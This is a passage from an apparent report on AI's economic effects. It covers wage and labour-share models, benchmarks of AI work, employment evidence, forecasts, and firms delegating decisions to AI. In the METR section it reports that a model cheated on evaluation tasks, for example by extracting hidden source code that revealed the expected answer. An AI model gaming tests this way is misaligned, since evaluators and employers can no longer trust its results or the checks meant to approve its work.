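Restrepo's argument that workers can't lose as a group relies on constant returns to scale, meaning doubling every input doubles output. Trammell and Korinek compare robots in such an economy to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers can specialise and gain as a group.

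Workers can lose if owners stop investing in the equipment that workers use. As robots improve, building them becomes more profitable than building equipment for people. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with one sector that uses only robots and another that uses workers and equipment. When equipment earns a third of the income in the workers' sector, wages rise only if productivity there grows more than half as fast as the robots improve. Restrepo's comparison omits this problem because his starting economy has no equipment for workers to lose.

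The fixed supply of land and other natural resources is a more general problem for wages. If machines multiply, each worker and machine has less land to work with. When people and machines are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate even if technology improves both equally, and fall if it improves only machines.

Wages do much better if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. Natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of income. With a 5 percent share, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages would still rise when only machines improve, as long as the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines was below 20.

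Korinek and Suh's results are worse for workers when they assume that fixed resources receive 10 percent of income. Even if the set of human tasks shrinks by only 1 percent a year, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. In the same scenario without fixed resources, wages grow forever. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it, so it is unclear how soon resources would become this important.

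Automated research could push wages back up. In another of Korinek and Suh's extensions, AI speeds up discoveries that make workers and machines equally more productive, and wages grow rapidly even after workers are no longer scarce. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

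However, research doesn't have to help workers and machines equally. Once labour is no longer a bottleneck, developers usually have more to gain from improving machines, because machines far outnumber workers. Workers benefit from a new material or a better way to organise a factory if it makes their own hours more productive, but a cheaper robot may only lower the wage at which they can compete.

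### Do the last tasks hold everything up?

All of this assumes that machines will learn to do all or nearly all tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that this will take a long time because of bottleneck tasks, or "weak links". Suppose AI could do an unlimited amount of the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of US GDP. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by only 18 percent, because the other two thirds of the economy would limit output. Most of the benefit will therefore come only once machines can do the vast majority of tasks, as Jones also argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

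If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, Jones and Tonetti project economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent and becomes explosive by around 2060.

Workers' future depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines can never do the last 3 percent of tasks, the share of income going to capital eventually falls to zero, the opposite of Restrepo's result. This happens because machines make everything else so plentiful that nearly all spending goes to the work that people still do. Growth eventually slows to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks. If machines can do every task, capital receives all the income. In the projection based on historical patterns, the two cases look almost identical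 for the next 75 years.

The projections rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The projections also depend on the elasticity. Unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 50 percent if the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.3, and would more than triple GDP if it were 0.75.

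Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen much earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones considers. Such critics can accept that weak links exist and still think AI will remove them quickly. History is a poor guide here, since no earlier machine could learn such a wide range of tasks.

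Trammell and Korinek also give a reason to doubt that any essential task will always need human workers. If people can build a machine to do the task, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make it worth building.

### Physical work as the last bottleneck

Physical work is an obvious candidate for a lasting weak link. Moravec's paradox is that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room, but easily do things people find hard, such as arithmetic. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, uses the paradox to argue that the labour share need not fall to zero.

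In his example, output depends equally on cognitive and physical work, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. After 11.5 years, machines can do all the cognitive work, and the labour share falls from 100 to 50 percent. It stays there until machines can also do all the physical work, 92 years from the start, and then falls to zero.

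For the labour share to stay positive forever, some essential physical task must be impossible to automate at any cost, or computing power must stop growing. Bara attributes his result to the much higher cost of automating physical work. But Restrepo's model already allows some tasks to need far more computing power than others, and in Bara's example a large but finite cost only delays the labour share's decline towards zero.

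The delay might also be much shorter than 92 years. According to Trammell and Korinek, the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for the last six years. If that pace continued, machines in Bara's example could do the physical work after about 22 years. Replacing more than the example's half a million workers would take longer, while better robot software could shorten the wait. Still, two decades of high demand for physical work would cover much of the career of someone now training as an electrician.

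### Work that people want other people to do

The last human tasks may be ones where the customer wants a human. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. If society reserves enough of them for people, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. AEI's *The end of work not yet maybe not ever* makes a similar case for a "human premium", arguing that richer societies want more experiences and relationships.

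Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) formalizes the argument before arguing against it. In its example, people value machine-made goods up to ten times as much as human services, but they eventually have enough machine-made goods. The essay's formula gives workers about 12 percent of all spending when there are two units of machine-made goods per unit of human services, about half when there are five, and 99 percent when there are ten. Workers' share rises because someone who already has many robot-built cars gains almost nothing from another and would rather buy a concert ticket.

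The essay then argues that this probably won't keep the labour share high. People will also be able to spend money on other scarce things, such as beachfront land and historical artefacts. Armies, lawyers and advertisers compete with rivals, so they may never have as many machines as they want. Human services also take up the customer's time. If machines offer a much better way to spend an evening, people might not go to a concert even if the ticket were free.

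The essay's main objection is that inventors keep creating new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on songs, but people went on to buy new goods such as cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola has kept its identity and can limit its own supply, yet its original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as competitors brought out new drinks.

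These are analogies, and the essay admits that human sport and chess might be exceptions. Its best evidence is a study by the economist Joachim Hubmer. He found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and that machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both should have helped workers, but the labour share fell because firms found so many new uses for capital.

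Forethought makes no firm prediction about wages. In the simplest models they rise because people keep some comparative advantage, but Forethought thinks they could also fall to zero if nobody wants to spend time on human services. A small human sector could also survive even if labour's share of income became tiny. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses and sailboats has never approached zero, even though engines replaced them for nearly every use. But a few star performers might earn most of the money in such a sector, so it would do little for everyone else.

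### Which assumption decides whether workers gain

The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the last essential tasks and about what remains scarce once machines can do them.

| Model | Can machines eventually do all essential work? | Other important assumption | Wage in the long run | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, endless human tasks | No, some tasks always remain | Investment keeps up with automation | Keeps growing | Stays above zero |
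| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Yes | Productivity otherwise stays the same | Falls to what a machine earns | Tends to zero |
| Korinek and Suh, automated research | Nearly all or all | Discoveries help workers and machines equally | Grows rapidly | Falls |
| Restrepo | Yes | Only labour and computing power are scarce | Settles at or below the cost of replacement | Tends to zero |
| Trammell and Korinek, with land | Yes | Machines are perfect substitutes, and only they improve | Falls | Tends to zero |
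| Jones and Tonetti, incomplete automation | No, 3% of tasks remain | Tasks are hard to substitute | Grows, but slowly in the end | Tends to 100% |
| Bara, permanent physical bottleneck | No | Cognitive and physical work have fixed shares of income | Keeps growing | Stays constant |
| Forethought | Yes, except where customers want a human | New machine-made goods compete for money and time | Uncertain | Probably tends to zero |

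The most important assumption is whether some essential work stays human. If it does, workers gain in the long run, as long as investment keeps up and natural resources don't run short. If machines can do all essential work, the labour share falls towards zero, and wages rise only if new technology also makes people more productive, or if people and machines remain different enough to complement each other.

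Even in the worst of these cases, the economy as a whole gets richer, so a person who owns enough capital could gain while her wage falls.

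## How much work AI can do now, and what has happened to jobs and pay

By mid-2026, AI systems could do many individual office tasks about as well as experienced professionals, but they still failed at most whole freelance projects. Their effect on total employment was too small for researchers to detect clearly, although young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI may already have been worse off. Forecasts for the next few years range from slight job losses to AI that could do all office work before 2028.

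### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI built *GDPval* (2025) to test AI on the work that professionals do. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, and a task takes a professional seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a customer, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards from the World Health Organization. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie.

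*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score in February 2026, at 74 percent. Experts preferred its work in 60 percent of comparisons and declared a tie in another 14 percent. Later models probably do better. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on its own version of the test, but that version only compares AI models with each other, not with people.

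AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a test made by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The test consists of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Freelancers had already completed the projects for paying clients, taking an average of 29 hours and charging an average of $600 per project. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

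When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (The Decoder, a technology news site, gives 16.1 percent). Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra.

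Part of the improvement came from giving the agents more time, better software and feedback. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the right software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. If every attempt used the full $150, Fable 5's low success rate would bring the cost of each acceptable project to about $950, more than the average client paid a freelancer. The true figure is lower because many attempts cost less than the limit.

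Someone also has to check whether each project succeeded. One client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge to save money, but the AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent.

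Neither test represents office work as a whole. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design and video because its projects had to be ones that judges could assess by looking or listening. AI is weaker at this work than at the research and writing that most GDPval tasks involve.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent usually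 finishes much faster than a person.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Using a revised method, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is roughly sevenfold growth a year.

During 2026, the models outgrew the test. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder reported. Cheating then made the results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how one scores such attempts:

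| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The cheating is a problem for employers too, because an agent that cheats on a test might also cheat on whatever check a firm uses to approve its work.

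Outside software, how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They can finish some digital art in minutes instead of the hours a person would need, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

### Why a job is harder than its tasks

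All three tests give the AI a clear request and everything it needs to fulfil it. In real jobs, much of the work is finding out what a client or manager wants, knowing how the firm does things and noticing when a request is a bad idea. METR therefore compares an AI agent with a new employee or outside contractor rather than someone who knows the project well. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

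Another test reviewed by Brand and Burnham suggests that AI does much worse in a messy setting. APEX-Agents consists of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that each take people about two hours. The agent has to find what it needs among duplicate files, half-finished work and documents about other clients. The best score in February 2026 was 30 percent, far below the best GDPval score, although GDPval tasks take people more than three times as long. The messy setting may not explain the whole gap, because the makers of APEX-Agents designed its tasks to be hard for AI.

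Errors can also add up over a series of tasks. Suppose a purchasing department needs ten steps to find a supplier and sign a contract, and an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time. If nobody corrects its mistakes, it will get all ten steps right only about 35 percent of the time.

A firm can have someone check the AI's work, but checking reduces the saving. Suppose AI does a seven-hour task in a few minutes and a professional has to redo 26 percent of the results from scratch. If checking takes an hour, the professional spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, which saves 60 percent of the time. If checking takes three hours, the time saved falls to about 31 percent, so an AI that works a hundred times faster than a person may cut costs by only about a third.

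Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores on these tests would change professional jobs rather than eliminate them. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers have begun to do. This seems right for the current tests, but it is less reassuring about future systems because developers are also trying to make AI better at planning and checking.

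### Robots in a Shanghai shop

Automation of physical work is further behind. In a live broadcast on November 2 and 3, 2026, the Chinese manufacturer Agibot had six humanoid robots work a 24-hour shift in an operating convenience store in Shanghai. According to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), they completed 1,730 tasks, including 369 item retrievals and deliveries and 147 coffees. The most common task was greeting customers, which they did 683 times. If all six robots worked throughout, each completed about one task every five minutes.

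Four of the six passed the company's assessment. The robot that checked the shelves failed to keep up with sales. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin during the night, left its route and ended up outside the shop.

The trial was a manufacturer's publicity event, and the reports omit how often people helped the robots and what the shift cost. TechSpot also cites a January 2026 report that humanoid robots worked at about half the speed of people, though factories were buying them anyway. This can make sense for an employer if the robots need little supervision, because a robot that works at half speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in ten hours.

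The Shanghai trial doesn't contradict the assumption of Korinek and colleagues that robots will lag behind until 2030, because a shop is an easier place for a robot to work than most building sites or private homes. The trial does suggest that it might become possible to automate simple retail and food service work before skilled trades.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Some of the strongest evidence that AI has already reduced employment comes from US payroll records. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from the payroll company ADP to study workers aged 22 to 25. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports their estimate that generative AI has lowered this group's employment in the most exposed occupations by 16 percent relative to less exposed work. Because the figure is relative, it could mean that exposed jobs for young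 people fell by 16 percent while other jobs held steady, or that exposed jobs held steady while the others grew by 19 percent.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could also have reduced the hiring of young programmers. The study accounts for shocks that affect a whole firm, so a software company that cut all hiring equally would not produce the 16 percent. But a company that had hired too many junior programmers in particular, and then stopped recruiting them, would look much like one that had replaced them with AI.

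The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used official records in Denmark to study how AI chatbots had changed earnings and employment. They estimated effects close to zero as of 2024, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. Comparing existing workers could miss graduates who never got a job, but comparing workplaces should pick up at least some of a fall in hiring. The more important limitation is that the estimates only run to 2024, when most people used AI to draft or summarise text and agents that could complete a day's work didn't yet exist.

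Freelancers may feel the effects sooner, because a client can stop ordering work without laying anyone off. A study by Teutloff and colleagues, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50 percent. Demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent.

Newer data for the whole economy don't settle whether AI is affecting employment. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis from October 14, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI as mixed.

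These results can all be true. Suppose young people in the most exposed occupations hold 2 percent of all jobs. If a sixth of those jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by about 0.3 percent, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. The loss could still be serious for recent computer science graduates.

### The survey behind the "90 percent" headlines

In August 2026, news articles such as *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that about 90 percent of executives had seen no effect of AI on jobs. The figure comes from Yotzov and colleagues, who worked with three central banks to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, so the answers were at least seven months old when the articles appeared. The question covered the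 previous three years, and AI was much weaker for most of that period.

More than 90 percent of firms reported no effect on employment, with the share ranging from 81 percent in Australia to 95 percent in Germany. 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. The average effect on employment was close to zero in every country, from a fall of 0.14 percent in Britain to a rise of 0.32 percent in Australia. These averages are rough because executives chose from five broad answers and the researchers assigned a number to each. For example, they counted any change of less than 5 percent as 2.5 percent.

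The headlines mostly left out the same executives' forecasts for the following three years. Of these executives, 26 percent expected AI to reduce employment at their firm, 63 percent expected no effect, and the rest expected an increase. On average, they predicted a 0.7 percent fall in employment, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. The predicted fall was 1.2 percent in the United States and 1.4 percent in Britain, where the prediction in early 2025 had been 0.8 percent. Executives also expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent.

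A smaller group of British firms that expected to shrink predicted that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, and the rest from more people leaving. This fits the US payroll evidence, because a firm that stops hiring mainly hurts people who are looking for their first job. It also means most of the lost jobs would never appear in a layoff announcement.

The executives might be wrong in either direction. Their past forecasts of their firms' sales and employment a year ahead have been fairly accurate, but nobody has experience of forecasting a technology that improves this fast. They used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, so many may not have known what the newest systems could do. On the other hand, the survey excludes jobs at firms that don't exist yet, and executives can't easily predict how many jobs cheaper goods and higher incomes will create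 elsewhere. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Many companies nevertheless say that they are cutting jobs because of AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *CEOs planning job cuts*, lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce among them. He also describes a survey by the consulting firm Mercer of 825 top executives and 1,650 heads of human resources in sixteen countries, in which 99 percent expected AI-driven layoffs at their companies within two years.

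Mercer's 99 percent is far higher than the 26 percent who expected lower employment in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, but the two surveys asked about different things. Even one layoff could justify a yes to Mercer's question, while the other survey asked about AI's overall effect on the firm's workforce. A company that lays off 300 customer support workers because of AI and hires 300 engineers could therefore answer yes to Mercer and report no change in employment in the other survey.

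The results of the central banks' survey also depend on the size of the firms surveyed. The German part includes firms with just one employee, and a bakery with six staff may have nobody whose work AI can do. Larger firms expected bigger job cuts. A few very large companies could lay off tens of thousands of people while nine in ten firms truthfully reported no change.

Companies also have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Greater efficiency sounds better than overhiring or falling sales. But this explanation doesn't seem to impress investors. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh whom Tangermann quotes, found that share prices on average barely moved after companies announced layoffs they attributed to AI. This doesn't show whether AI caused the cuts, since investors may have disbelieved the explanation or already expected the savings.

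Finally, a company may cut staff because of what it expects AI to do later. AI is then the real reason for the layoffs, but productivity hasn't improved yet. Ma warns that such cuts could delay the improvement, because workers who fear for their jobs become more hostile to AI, and workers' attitude to AI is one of the best predictors of whether a firm benefits from it.

Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because they include cuts that had other causes and leave out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI.

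### When larger effects might come

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

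Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which the group converts into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting systems can speed it up further. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while the group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, put it in February 2027.

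This is serious evidence, but much of it depends on one uncertain estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

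The forecast for AI research could come true with almost no adoption by ordinary firms, because an AI company can use its own systems immediately. The forecast for white-collar work is about what AI will be able to do, not whether insurers, hospitals and town councils will have stopped employing office workers by the end of 2027.

Macroeconomists expect little disruption to growth in the near future. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that those polled on November 30, 2026, expected the US economy to keep growing, with the next recession most likely to start in 2029 or later. They thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. Their growth forecast is similar to that of other professional forecasters, so they seem to assume that AI will affect the economy mostly through investment for now, while its use elsewhere spreads gradually. Economists can hold this view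 and still worry about jobs. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that hundreds of them called for immediate action on AI's economic effects in July 2026.

People who build AI and people who work elsewhere also have very different expectations of it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and US adults for *The AI expectations gap*. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Fifty-nine percent of the staff said that AI already cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work.

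Anthropic's staff may see new AI abilities earlier than everyone else. They may also generalise too much from programming, which suits AI unusually well because a computer can test the result. The two groups agreed more about the consequences. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong.

The forecasts of AI's abilities and of the economy could both be right for a while if firms are slow to use AI. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, cognitive occupations receive about 62 percent of all pay. If AI could do all of that work but firms still used it in only 10 percent of instances, the rate for suitable tasks in mid-2026, it would perform about 6 percent of all work. That is between the modest and substantial scenarios. If firms used it in 60 percent of instances, it would perform 37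 percent, more than in the extreme scenario.

Past adoption may be a poor guide to how quickly firms would move from 10 to 60 percent. Until now, firms have usually had to reorganise their work around AI's weaknesses. An AI that could learn a firm's procedures, ask staff what they need and check its own results would require much less reorganisation, and firms that used it would put pressure on their competitors to follow.

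## Which management decisions a firm would hand to AI, and why

A firm can hand decision rights to AI one kind of decision at a time. Whether this is profitable depends mostly on how much a mistake would cost the firm and how much it would have to spend for a person to catch it.

### The parts of a manager's job

AI could take over some parts of management long before others. For the purchasing manager, the parts look like this:

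| Part | Example | What would have to be true for AI to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finding out what suppliers charge | The facts are in records that AI can read, or people will tell it |
| Predicting | Estimating the chance of a late delivery | Past cases resemble future ones, and AI learns how its forecasts turned out |
| Weighing goals | Deciding how much extra to pay for reliability | The owners can state the trade-off, or AI can infer it from their past choices |
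| Allocating money and people | Moving $200,000 from packaging to spare parts | Someone can compare the results of different uses within a reasonable time |
| Negotiating | Agreeing a price with a supplier | AI knows the firm's limits and keeps them secret, and suppliers trust it to commit the firm |
| Supervising | Noticing that a buyer favours a friend's company | AI can observe the work that matters, and staff accept its instructions |
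| Answering for the result | Explaining a failed contract to the board | AI has something to lose, or the firm accepts that no individual will take the blame |

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, argue that firms can more easily delegate a task to a machine when they can state its objective. (Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist at the time, though OpenAI did not support the work.) Objectives are often harder to state than they look. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) gives the example of a manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price, who could not take advantage of a fall in the market. Telling her to buy at the lowest price also fails, because the cheapest supplier may sell poor materials or be in trouble with its workers or regulators. Owners give managers discretion because they can't list every such complication in advance. That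 discretion is worth less once a machine can calculate the best choice, but Fagan notes that no corporation has eliminated it yet.

In negotiations, people have long gained an advantage by sending someone who is less desperate for a deal than they are. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that a firm could choose an AI negotiator's preferences much more freely than a person's, and that this could lead to a race to the bottom. Suppose a part is worth $100,000 to the buyer and costs the supplier $80,000 to make. If the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than $88,000 and the supplier's agent refuses to take less than $92,000, they will fail to make a deal that would have been worth $20,000 to the two firms together.

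Responsibility for the result is the hardest part of a decision to hand to AI, because someone must still answer for the result even if AI does the work better. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that an AI's output is both a piece of work and a possible action of the organisation, which someone may have to defend.

### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide decisions into prediction, which is estimating what will happen, and judgement, which is knowing how much each outcome matters.

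Suppose one supplier charges $100,000 and has a 10 percent chance of delivering late, while another charges $106,000 and has a 2 percent chance. AI may estimate these chances better than any buyer. But the cheaper supplier is the better choice only if a late delivery would cost the firm less than $75,000. Delivery records don't show that cost, which depends on which customers would be let down and how much the firm cares about keeping them.

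In more recent work, Agrawal and his co-authors conclude that better AI tools make flexible human judgement more valuable and full automation less likely. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply that AI agents are learning judgement as well. This is plausible for routine decisions. After observing a thousand of a manager's choices, an agent could work out that she treats a late delivery as a $75,000 loss. It would have more trouble if the firm had just promised a new customer never to deliver late, because none of her past choices would reflect that promise.

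### Passing hard problems upward

Firms also use managers to ration expertise. In a 2000 model by the economist Luis Garicano, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to someone who knows more. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors in the 1920s, said that in his own job he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version with two layers. The number of workers one expert can support is:

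workers per expert = 1 / (expert's time per question × share of problems workers can't solve)

Suppose each worker handles one problem a week, solves 80 percent of problems alone and takes the rest to an expert, who spends a tenth of her week on each question. One expert can then support 50 workers, who bring her ten questions a week. If AI agents did the routine work instead and solved 98 percent of the problems, she could support 500 agents.

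Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful and that all AI agents know the same amount. What happens to people then depends on how much that is:

- If AI knows about as much as today's workers, the best experts switch to supporting AI agents. The least knowledgeable people lose, because they compete with AI and have to get help from weaker experts. Some of the better workers move up into problem-solving.
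- If AI knows as much as today's experts, it answers the workers' questions, and the weaker experts go back to routine work. Both the least and the most knowledgeable people gain.
- If AI can only give advice, because of its limits or because of regulation, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, but the economy produces less than it would with autonomous agents.

A law that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore reduce inequality at some cost in output.

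The model is about knowledge rather than authority. When a worker asks an AI system a hard question and follows its answer, the model doesn't distinguish advice from orders. It also assumes that workers always know when they are stuck, but an AI agent that mistakes a hard problem for an easy one won't pass it on. If the 500 agents recognised only half the problems they couldn't solve, the expert would get five questions a week and five other problems would go wrong without her hearing about them.

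### When the person with the right to decide doesn't decide

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. In their model, a boss who hasn't studied the options accepts her subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough that the proposal will probably be better than doing nothing.

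If a proper look at an order takes 20 minutes, a purchasing manager who approves 300 orders a day can investigate at most 24 of them in an eight-hour day. She has formal authority over all 300, but the AI agent has real authority over at least 276. The firm would lose very little control by removing her approval from those 276, because she already approves them without investigating them.

Aghion and Tirole also give bosses a reason to give up formal authority, which is that subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when they expect to be overruled. This reason seems to mostly disappear with AI agents, which need computing power rather than motivation. A firm therefore loses almost nothing by keeping the right to overrule an agent, though using that right takes someone's time.

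### A rule for dropping human approval

A firm that requires approval pays for the review and for the errors the reviewer misses. A firm that drops approval pays for all the errors. It should therefore drop approval when:

cost of review > reduction in the chance of an error × loss from an error

Suppose human review of an AI decision costs $20 and cuts the chance of an error from 2 percent to 1 percent. Review is then worth its cost only when more than $2,000 is at stake ($20 divided by 0.01), so the firm should delegate decisions below that amount and require approval for those above it. For 10,000 orders a month with $500 at stake in each, reviews would cost $200,000 and prevent only $50,000 of losses.

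The amount at stake in a purchase is what the firm would lose from a mistake, which can be much less than the price. A mistaken $50,000 order of standard paper may cost the firm only a few hundred dollars if the supplier takes returns.

The line moves when the inputs change:

| Situation | Cost of review | Chance of error without and with review | Approval pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | 2% and 1% | $2,000 |
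| Better AI makes a quarter as many errors | $20 | 0.5% and 0.25% | $8,000 |
| Waiting for approval costs another $30 | $50 | 2% and 1% | $5,000 |
| A tired reviewer catches one error in ten | $20 | 2% and 1.8% | $10,000 |
| Software makes reviewing faster | $5 | 2% and 1% | $500 |

Better AI leads to more delegation because a reviewer has fewer errors to catch. The price of AI isn't in the formula, but cheaper AI increases delegation indirectly. It makes many small decisions worth taking for the first time, such as renegotiating a $40 monthly subscription, and nearly all of these are small enough to delegate. However, a firm that invests in better tools for reviewers may sensibly keep people involved in more decisions.

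Human review can also make decisions worse. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together. If reviewers introduce more errors than they remove, requiring their approval isn't worthwhile, however high the stakes.

A firm that uses both AI and people also has to choose who decides last. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Hongda Zhong in which each decision-maker in a chain may correct an error or introduce a new one. In this model, the last decision-maker should be the one with the highest ratio of the probability of correcting an error to the probability of introducing one. If AI corrects 80 percent of errors but spoils 5 percent of good decisions, its ratio is 16. A person who corrects 60 percent and spoils 2 percent has a ratio of 30, so she should go last, even though AI catches more errors. If AI improved until it spoiled only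 1 percent of good decisions, its ratio would be 80, and the firm would do better to let AI check her decisions.

### Where the rule misleads

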